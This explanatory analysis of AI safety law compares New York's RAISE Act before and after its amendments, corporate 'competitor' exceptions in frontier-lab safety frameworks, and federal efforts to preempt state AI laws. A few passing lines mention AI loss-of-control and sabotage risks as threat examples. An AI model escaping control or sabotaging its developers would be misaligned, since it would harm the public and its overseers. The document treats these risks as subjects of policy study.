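New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate has published both the 2025 text, as *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), and its replacement, as *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

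| | As passed in 2025 | After the governor's amendments | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs, plus smaller models derived from these if they cost over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, counting later modifications, at any cost | Mixed |
| Companies with the main duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing to train such models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue | Mostly weaker |
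| Dangerous models | No deployment at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban, but the company must follow its own safety framework | Weaker |
| Shutdown | No duty | No duty | Same |
| Audit | No duty | No duty | Same |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Weaker, because of the definition |
| Harm threshold | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | Mostly stronger |
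| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Weaker |
| Start date | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 | Weaker |

The row on incident reports shows why definitions need to be checked separately. Under the 2025 text, a developer had to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) within 72 hours if the theft was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Under the amended act, such a theft counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The deadline is the same, but a report that could have helped prevent harm may now arrive after the harm has occurred. SB 53 has the same definition.

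The meaning of "deploy" changed too. In the 2025 text, it included a company's own use of a model for anything other than development, testing or legal compliance. The ban on deploying a model when doing so posed an unreasonable risk would therefore have stopped a company from using a dangerous model internally. In the amended act, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party. For internal use, the company must instead assess the risks and send the state a summary.

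The new revenue test favours well-funded companies with few customers. A start-up that spends $300 million on computing to train a model and earns $50 million a year would have had every duty in the 2025 text. Under the amended act, it must publish basic facts about the model and report serious incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework unless its revenue and that of its affiliates together exceed $500 million. Below that threshold, it would not face the act's main fines even if it hid an incident, because the attorney general can impose them only on large developers.

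Other changes strengthened the act. An accident that seriously injured 60 people would meet the new harm threshold but not the old one. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the 2025 text also had a narrower test of causation. Harm done by another person using the model counted only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's conduct and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Under the amended act, the developer's conduct need only "materially contribute" to the harm.

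New York also gained an office to supervise large developers, who must register with it and fund its work. The office can require further reports and can reject a developer's proposed timetable for internal-risk summaries, whereas California lets the developer set any reasonable timetable. However, state officials lost an explicit right to see a company's safety plan with almost nothing blacked out. The new office may be able to restore some of that access through regulations.

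Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments addressed this by bringing the act closer to California's. Davis Polk (2026) quotes a description of the final version as "a strong and sensible standard".

A company might struggle to apply a ban on "unreasonable risk" before a release, so the concern about specificity is fair. Legislators could have listed the test results that would make a release unreasonable, but they removed the ban instead. The concern also doesn't explain the lower fines, since a $10 million fine is as specific as a $1 million one. Matching California's rules would save companies some duplicate work, but it does not require lower fines, and New York still kept its own 72-hour deadline.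 Unlike California, New York also kept the act's original title, which includes the word "safety". The loss of the release ban and the tenfold cut in fines therefore fit the definition of dilution better than anything in SB 53, unless the new office makes up for them.

### Estimating the combined effect

Several moderate changes can remove most of a law's effect. Suppose that under the baseline text, developers report 100 incidents a year and the regulator takes action on 20 of them. In the new text, 60% of developers stay covered, half of incidents remain reportable and enforcement is half as likely. If the exempt developers had the same number of incidents each as the others, 60 incidents are left after the first change and 30 after the second. The regulator now acts on one report in ten instead of one in five, which makes three actions a year. The law keeps 15% of its original effect:

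0.60 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.15

Someone who looked at each change separately, or averaged them, might guess that about half the effect was left.

The multiplication assumes that the three changes are independent, so that exempt developers have the same mix of incidents as the others and enforcement falls equally for all of them. If all 50 incidents that are still reportable happen at covered developers, the regulator will act on five, or 25% of the original number. If 40 of the 50 happen at exempt developers, the regulator will receive only ten reports and act on one, or 5%. An analyst who does not know how the changes overlap should give the range from 5% to 25% as well as the central figure.

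Penalties need separate treatment because their effect on behaviour is not proportional to their size. Suppose a company can save $2 million by skipping a required test, and there is an even chance that the regulator will find out and impose the maximum fine. A $10 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million, so the company runs the test. A $1 million fine has an expected cost of $500,000, so the company skips the test. With either fine, the company would skip a test that cost $6 million and run one that cost $300,000. A tenfold cut like New York's can remove the whole deterrent or none of it, depending on the cost of compliance and how much the company fears bad publicity.

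### Firms that move into an exemption

A law may come to cover a smaller share of companies than it did when it passed, because companies can reorganize to fit an exemption. Yew and colleagues call this behaviour *avoision*, meaning conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its intent and saves the company money. They examined how firms might avoid the European Union's AI Act by staying outside its scope, qualifying for an exemption or choosing a category with lighter duties. They cite an estimate that compliance may raise development costs by up to 17%.

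A company can postpone its duties by passing off product development as research. It could hire scarce specialists and patent the results without publishing anything useful to other scientists. Once its competitors had fallen behind, it could start selling the product and accept the duties. It could also build a dataset under the research exemption and take little care to keep it out of commercial products.

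The open-source exemption is meant to reward companies for sharing technology that others can use and improve. It does not cover high-risk systems, and it exempts general-purpose models from only some duties, provided their developers publish the weights and certain other information. But a company could claim the exemption while sharing very little. It could release a model with a restrictive licence or poor documentation, or one that costs too much for almost anyone else to run. It could also leave out the safety filters that other firms would need to use the model lawfully.

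A size threshold can have the same effect. The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Through *distillation*, a company can use a large model to train a smaller one that is almost as capable but stays below the threshold. New York's 2025 text had closed this loophole by covering distilled models that cost more than $5 million to train. The amendments removed that clause, a change that is easy to overlook because the clause was in a definition.

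Yew and colleagues acknowledge that courts may reject some of these largely untested strategies. In American patent law, several defendants tried to use an exemption for experiments to protect work that made them money, but failed. Yew and colleagues also note that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation. As a remedy, they suggest that technical standards specify what a company must share to qualify as open source.

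An analyst can account for this behaviour by repeating the calculation without the companies that could cheaply qualify for an exemption. If a third of the covered developers in the earlier example could cheaply qualify, the covered share would fall from 60% to 40%, and the law would keep 10% of its original effect instead of 15%.

### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count changed words instead of checking what the changes do. New York's amendments repealed and replaced the whole operative part of the act, so software that highlights differences would mark nearly every line, including duties that barely changed. The new text is also much longer than the old one, although it has no ban on dangerous releases. The California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) replaced the term "positive safety determination" with "limited duty exemption" but kept essentially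 the same definition. The new name sounds like a concession to industry, but it did not alter which models qualified.

A reader who misses a cross-reference may think a duty is stronger than it is. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical incidents, but its penalty clause applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Anyone who reads only the reporting clause will overestimate what the state can do to a smaller company.

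A loss can also look larger than it is until the reader follows the cross-references. SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only employees whose work deals with the risk of critical incidents, whereas SB 1047 protected employees generally and many contractors. But a later clause preserves the state's general whistleblower law, which still protects other employees who report violations of the AI law. They lose protection mainly when they report a danger that breaks no rule.

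Some cross-references are wrong. New York's amended act exempts companies' summaries of internal risks from public-records requests, but it cites the wrong section as the source of the duty to submit them. A court would probably read the clause as its drafters intended, though a requester could use the error to argue for disclosure. SB 1047's penalty for auditors cited the paragraph on publishing audit reports instead of the next paragraph, which banned false statements. That mistake mattered less because another part of the same sentence covered intentional violations.

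An analyst who compares only the first and last versions of a bill can also blame the wrong stage of the process for a lost provision. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) correctly notes that the final act lacks the outside audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts. But the text that the legislature passed in June 2025 had neither, so they were removed before Hochul negotiated her amendments.

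Summaries of a law can be wrong, so they can't replace the statute itself. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the RAISE Act as imposing audit duties and taking effect on 1 July 2027. Neither version of the act contains an audit duty or that date.

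## Judging clauses that depend on what competitors do

An analyst who compares drafts can find a clause that releases a company from a duty when its rivals ignore that duty, but cannot tell how much protection the clause will remove, because that depends on what the rivals do after the text is final. In AI, such clauses appear mostly in companies' own safety frameworks. They let a company weaken its safeguards when a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones, on the argument that anyone who wants to do harm can already use the rival's model.

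The company is then measuring marginal risk against a competitor's model. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), reviews this practice for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. They accept that marginal risk is often a sensible measure. A company can compare its model with what people could do without AI, the models available in 2023 or its own previous model, and a rival's carelessness doesn't make any of these baselines more dangerous.

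European transport regulation also compares new systems with existing ones, but it requires a new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The nearest precedent they found is virus research, where one more laboratory may add little risk if several already work with the same virus, but those laboratories answer to strict regulators.

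### The wording in six frameworks

As of October 2025, thirteen organisations had published a safety framework. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The count depends on how one reads some vague passages. Microsoft considered how much a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Amazon asked whether a model gives attackers material help beyond public research and existing tools such as internet search. In these passages, neither company mentions lowering a safeguard after a rival's release.

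OpenAI's clause was the most explicit. Its first Preparedness Framework, in 2023, had nothing of the kind. The version of April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a system with high or critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and four conditions then apply:

1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
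2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.
4. It shares information to validate this claim.

Google DeepMind's 2024 framework had no such clause either. In February 2025 the company added a sentence saying that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, which made all its promises potentially conditional. It removed the sentence that September but kept a narrower provision that lets it lower the recommended security for a model that is not meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. An analyst who noticed only the deletion would think that the company no longer compared itself with rivals.

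Meta's framework of February 2025 includes a comparison with other models in its definition of danger. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model". If a rival has already released a model that could enable the same attack, Meta's model may never reach the threshold that triggers the strictest safeguards. Meta would not have to announce that it was lowering its safeguards, so outsiders would have no announcement to alert them. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

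### Three judgements about a rival

Before a company can claim that lowering its safeguards does little harm, it must show that a rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully increase total risk. Williams and colleagues found no framework that explained how to do this.

Companies have trouble with the first step even with their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later had access to a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was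 low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A competitor working from public test results and press releases will struggle to settle a question that a reviewer with that much access could not. Joint testing would help, and rivals have occasionally done it, but a company that has cut its safeguards may not want to take part.

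The second step is difficult because developers keep some safeguards secret, for commercial reasons or to avoid helping attackers. Testing a model's behaviour may not reveal everything its developer did before release. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, and most companies seem to lack a rigorous way to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

Mistakes in these two steps can lead to the same wrong decision. A company that overestimates its rival's model, or overlooks one of its safeguards, gains permission to lower its own. Commercial pressure makes both mistakes more tempting. Even an unbiased company could easily go wrong, because all three judgements have to be right. If it gets each one right four times in five, and the errors are independent, it will get all three right only about half the time:

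0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

### How total risk can rise

The third judgement depends on the kind of harm. The companies' argument is most convincing for the theft of model weights. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, a thief gains little by stealing one, and expensive protection against theft adds little safety. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to allow this comparison with open models for security measures. Williams and colleagues say it is less clear whether the code allows the same reasoning for other safeguards.

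For deliberate misuse, the argument that matching a rival's weaker safeguards adds no risk holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Suppose 100 people a year want help with a serious attack, firm A's safeguards stop all of them, and firm B's stop none. At first, 70 of them find B's model and 30 give up. If A then drops to B's level, the number who get help rises from 70 to 100, a 43% increase. The increase would be zero only if all 100 had found B's model.

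The number of accidents, by contrast, grows with the number of users. Suppose firm A has 100 million users and its model seriously harms 1 in 10 million of them each year, for instance through bad medical advice. Firm B has 10 million users, and its model seriously harms 1 in 1 million of them each year.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Total expected harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 million users × 1 in 10 million = 10 | 10 million users × 1 in 1 million = 10 | 20 |
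| After A loosens its safeguards | 100 million users × 9 in 10 million = 90 | 10 million users × 1 in 1 million = 10 | 100 |

B's rate is 10 in 10 million, so A is still "more protective" than B after loosening its safeguards, even though total expected harms have risen from 20 to 100 a year. The third condition in a clause like OpenAI's would allow this if it stood alone, because it compares the two companies' levels of protection and ignores how many people use each product. The first condition, on overall risk, should prevent it. If "meaningfully" meant an increase of more than 5%, A could add only one expected harm a year, which would raise its rate from 1 to 1.1 in 10 million. But the framework leaves OpenAI to assess whether overall risk has meaningfully increased.

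Loss of control over an AI system is another risk that a developer can increase even when a rival is already careless. If each of two models has an independent 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does so is 1.99%, almost double. The models might also interact and make matters worse.

Small increases compound as well. If companies make ten successive changes, and each raises total risk by 5% over the level just before it, the final risk is 63% higher:

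1.05^10 ≈ 1.63

Each company could honestly report that its own change was minor. If all of them had to stay within 5% of the original level, the second change would exceed the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned about this "risk creep".

The decline can also be sudden. Suppose four careful companies have clauses of this kind and a fifth releases a powerful model with hardly any safeguards. All four may then lower their safeguards at once, and the least careful company in effect sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's third condition would slow the decline, because a company that must keep stronger safeguards than its rival cannot undercut it. But a newcomer with even weaker safeguards would still lower the minimum again.

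### How Anthropic reversed its starting point

In Anthropic's policy, the comparison with competitors began as a rare exception and now shapes the whole document. The first version, in September 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe and AI could help with the defence. Even then, Anthropic would act only in consultation with government authorities.

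The October 2024 version made it much easier for Anthropic to lower its safeguards. The company could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk "would be small". Anthropic no longer had to consult the government about the decision, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI and invest significantly in urging the US government to regulate. The clause was still in place in May 2025.

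Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, turned the structure around. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain the reversal. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors fell short. Under the new one, it starts from a lower level and adopts stronger safeguards if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead. An appendix on competitors describes three situations:

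- If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
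- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

None of these situations covers a close race with one careless competitor, so the new appendix does not oblige Anthropic to delay in that case, even if every other competitor is careful. Nor does it require a delay when Anthropic is unsure about its competitors, because the duty begins only when the company has clear or strong evidence about them. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell. The 2024 clause, by contrast, kept the safeguards in place unless Anthropic decided that a rival's conduct justified lowering them.

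Some of Anthropic's commitments remain unconditional. It will keep its existing protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and it will publish regular risk reports. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in use. The commitments it gave up were mostly about future measures, including protecting its most capable models against theft by governments, which is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

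Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the three situations almost word for word. It adds that Anthropic remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so, which is a statement of intent. Anthropic first made this change in April and described it as a clarification.

The definition of "highly capable" changed more. In February the term covered a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. By July it applied if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if progress had doubled or was expected to double, plausibly because of automated research, with further acceleration likely. The July version specifies that this second condition is not met if overall progress is constant or slowing. If the pace of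 progress would have halved without AI's help and AI keeps it steady, AI has doubled the pace relative to what would have happened, but the threshold is not crossed and the first two duties in the appendix do not begin.

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a document published the day before had said Anthropic's newest released model did not appear to meet it. Both statements can be true, because one test concerns a company's rate of progress and the other a model's abilities. But the appendix applies to a "highly capable" model, so it is unclear whether the declaration brings the duty to delay any closer. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

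### The case for matching competitors

The companies mainly argue that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company pauses development to build safeguards while the others continue, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research and to advance the public benefit. A promise to pause regardless of what others do could therefore make the world less safe.

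OpenAI's framework points out that a rival's unprotected model limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce the risk. If an attacker can get the same help from that model, the staff who spent months building a safeguard might have prevented more harm by working on something else.

Strict promises can also discourage honesty. Anthropic's old policy gave the company a reason not to announce that a model had crossed a threshold, because the announcement could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. According to Williams and Freund, if Anthropic had been unable to build adequate safeguards in time, it could have paused and fallen behind, or used its exception and been tempted to argue that the added risk was small even when it was not. They prefer the third option, dropping the promise openly and publishing more about the risks. They also welcome the duty to match better safeguards,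 since it could lead companies to compete to improve them.

These are serious arguments, but the first depends on assumptions that the company making it has an interest in believing: that it is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, that the pause would be long enough for it to lose the lead, and that it would have more influence in first place than in second. The last assumption is doubtful. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "race to the top" in which a company's good practices spread because recruits ask its competitors for them. The blogger thezvi observes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company can also spread its practices this way from second or joint-first place.

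Recent delays provide some evidence. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced the delay on 30 November 2026 to improve safety and security, and that Amodei said it might last longer. It describes a delay to a model's release, whereas *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter from techtrenches.dev, quotes Amodei as moving the start of training from November to January. Either way, Anthropic slowed down without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It had also held back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June, and Amodei said it had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by doing so.

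The Mythos delay supports the claim that pausing alone harms a company. Both delays also show that a company can carry on despite that harm. Neither shows what would happen if a company had to pause until it could prove its models safe, which might take years. The defence is therefore stronger when a company has promised to pause indefinitely than when it has promised to wait a month or two.

It also implies that companies should want binding rules for everyone. In March 2026, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own reasoning required. According to techtrenches.dev, the company asked Congress in November to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. That request fits the company's reasoning better than its draft federal bill did.

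### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin listed version 3.0 among his complaints about Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi summarizes the charge as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei answered with a list of choices that had lost the company money or time, including its support for California's SB 53, strict filtering of biological questions and the delay of Mythos. These choices are evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up money or time for safety, but they do not establish whether it withdrew something it had promised.

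Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, had addressed the charge in February in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), writing for himself and not for Anthropic. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and that the text had specifically warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers did not adhere to similar ones. But he conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

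The old text supports Karnofsky, since the exception was public, but the way Anthropic presented the policy supports the critics. The exception was in a footnote, while the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. When Anthropic broadened the exception in October 2024, it wrote in its changelog that it was "maintaining our commitment" and described the most notable changes in detail, but did not mention the broader exception. Many readers took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

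The old policy also required Anthropic to explain in detail how it had reduced the risks once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not reached that threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced the threshold with a higher one and turned the required explanation into a recommendation for the industry. The timing deserves attention, but it does not prove that Anthropic raised the threshold because it was about to reach it. The company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, and the new risk reports may include some of what the old policy required it to explain.

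Anthropic therefore kept to the letter of its policy, but it withdrew protection that the public had reason to expect. How much was lost depends on whether the company would really have paused. Williams and Freund already doubted that it would, and after a negative first reaction they came to view the update more favourably. The defence explains why a company might refuse to promise an indefinite pause on its own, but not why it would leave out less demanding unconditional duties, such as the two that Williams and Freund propose: a minimum budget for safety goals, and board approval before any release above a certain level of capability. To that extent, the change goes further than the defence justifies and counts as dilution.

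### Questions for any such clause

GovAI's two reviews and Anthropic's policies report no case of a company lowering a safeguard under one of these clauses. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others press on without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen". The lack of reported cases is only weak evidence that the clauses have not been used, because companies could use some of them without announcing it. Google DeepMind's passage on security does not mention an announcement, and under Meta's definition there might be nothing to announce.

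An analyst can compare these clauses by asking who decides to relax the safeguard, on what evidence, with what notice, for how long, and what restores it. The table lists the answers for the clauses that Williams and colleagues quote and for Anthropic's newer policy.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company | The company | The company | The chief executive and a responsible officer, plus the board and a trust if the comparison plays a major role |
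| Evidence | Rigorous confirmation that a rival lacks comparable safeguards | Public models are about as capable and have weaker security | A rival has passed a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | An analysis of competitors' models and safeguards |
| Notice | Public acknowledgement, with no deadline | None in the clause | Acknowledgement of the overall risk, with no deadline | A risk report every three to six months |
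| Duration | No limit | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| What restores the safeguard | Nothing in the clause | Nothing in the clause | Nothing in the clause | A clear lead, or strong evidence that all relevant competitors are safe |

In every case, the company that would benefit makes the decision. Anthropic's current process is the most demanding, because its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help oversee the company, must approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role. But both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. The policy requires an outside review only when the report covers a highly capable model and omits important information, or when the trust requests one.

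Good evidence would let an outsider conclude that the company is wrong. OpenAI's promise to share information helps, although the clause doesn't specify who will receive it. Evidence is also more credible when a false statement has consequences. Techtrenches.dev complains that nobody outside Anthropic can verify the company's six-week delay, but accepts that there was some delay because Anthropic also disclosed one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

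Notice is most useful before the safeguard changes, when regulators and customers can still object. A report that appears every three to six months may come too late. SB 53's 30-day rule on weakened frameworks may not help either, because a company that uses an exception already in its framework could argue that it has not changed the framework. To find such exceptions, an analyst needs to read the document that the company files under the law, which may not be its best-known policy. Anthropic, for example, has a separate compliance framework, and Calvin complained that it is weaker.

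The three clauses from 2025 also set no end date. If a rival repairs its safeguards after two months and the company takes another ten to restore its own, the public has less protection for a year because of a two-month lapse. A government incurs a penalty for using a trade escape clause, but a company that lowers a safeguard under these clauses saves money until it restores it. The main drawbacks for the company are embarrassment and perhaps legal liability. Williams and colleagues suggest that a court may treat a company more harshly if it recognised a risk, protected against it and later removed the protection.

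If the rival has published its model's weights, the lapse is permanent, and a company could claim the exception forever. But the exception is justified only for harms that the public model can already cause. When the company trains a more capable model, it has to make the comparison again, because a safeguard that added little protection to the old model may be essential for the new one.

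## Following exemptions through omnibus and must-pass laws

A company's safety framework is fairly short, and anyone looking for exemptions knows which document to open. In an omnibus law, an exemption may be hundreds of pages away from the duty it weakens, or in a separate bill on defence spending. An analyst can follow it in five steps:

1. Find the vehicle, the bill that will carry the provision to a vote.
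2. Apply the bill's amendments to the laws they change. An instruction to replace "shall" with "may" in section 12 of another act means nothing until one reads section 12.
3. Read the definitions, including any that the bill borrows from other laws.
4. Read each savings clause to the end, because its last words may take back what its first words preserve.
5. Look for a late substitute, an amendment that replaces the whole text while the bill keeps its number, and repeat the comparison.

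| What to find | US Congress | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | The bill's page on Congress.gov, with its versions, committees and votes | The procedure page on EUR-Lex, with the proposal and each institution's position |
| Changes to other laws | The committee report, which normally shows existing law with the changes marked | The consolidated text of the existing law, next to the proposal |
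| Definitions and savings clauses | The bill itself, with the sponsors' section-by-section summary as a guide | The articles on scope and definitions, and the recitals that explain them |
| Late substitute | The manager's amendment, Rules Committee print or conference report | The "four-column document", which compares the three institutions' positions with the draft compromise |
| Stated reasons | The committee report and the Congressional Record | The Commission's explanatory memorandum |

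These documents are least complete when an analyst most needs them. If congressional leaders add a provision directly to a final package, no committee report will explain it. During EU negotiations, the public can often see four-column documents only through leaks or formal requests.

### The moratorium in the 2025 budget bill

In 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget bill containing President Trump's tax cuts. They used reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass budget measures by a simple majority. The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so one switched vote could have defeated it. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known about the moratorium and would have opposed the bill because of it.

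Provisions in a reconciliation bill must affect the budget, so supporters in the Senate, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. Cruz then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a Republican critic. The compromise shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on subjects such as child safety, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have argued in court that almost any costly duty was an undue burden, so the condition could have undone much of the exemption. Blackburn withdrew her support a day later.

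On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* lists state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans among the moratorium's opponents. The margin exaggerates how unpopular the moratorium was, since even Cruz voted to remove it once the compromise had collapsed. But the vote let senators reject the moratorium and still pass the tax cuts, a choice House members did not have when they voted on the whole bill.

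### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of a ban on state AI regulation soon tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, a must-pass bill that Congress passes every year. On 18 November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republicans were considering this. Trump urged them to do so "or pass a separate Bill", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). The consumer group Public Citizen objected that the ban would remove state protections without creating any federal ones. The attempt failed, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports.

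On 11 December, 23 days after Scalise's announcement, Trump signed Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to form a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. It also denied some federal broadband money to any state with an "onerous" AI law, much as the Senate's version of the moratorium would have done. The order directed the Commerce Department to list the state rules it considered onerous (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

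An executive order directs federal agencies and can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this argument immediately, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal regulation overrides laws like Colorado's 2024 act where they conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to override state laws either.

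But the administration can make a state law hard to keep. Colorado replaced its 2024 act before any court ruled on the Justice Department's challenge, though the lawsuit may not have been decisive, because legislators had already delayed the act. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to an AI safety bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) recounts. An analyst who searched only for federal statutes would miss both cases.

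In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override many state AI laws. Blackburn, who had abandoned the 2025 compromise, now led a bill that combined preemption with protections for children, artists and conservative speech. Lennett describes this combination as an attempt to overcome the earlier resistance, including from Republicans. In the example of the three legislators, Clark used the same method to win votes for her exemption.

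### The three-year freeze in the June 2026 draft

On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years, it would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people use the models. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the transparency and audit duties would also have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

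A freeze on laws about "development" covers more than safety laws. Trahan's office said the freeze would displace a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. The office also said the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill does not distinguish between federalizing a state law and preempting it.

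Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the draft turned the floor set by state laws into a "federal ceiling". Another safety advocate, Brendan Steinhauser, praised its attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the technology industry would use the freeze to challenge a wide range of state measures in court. Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). But the leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Obernolte's former partner on an AI task force, said the draft could not be the basis for a productive discussion.

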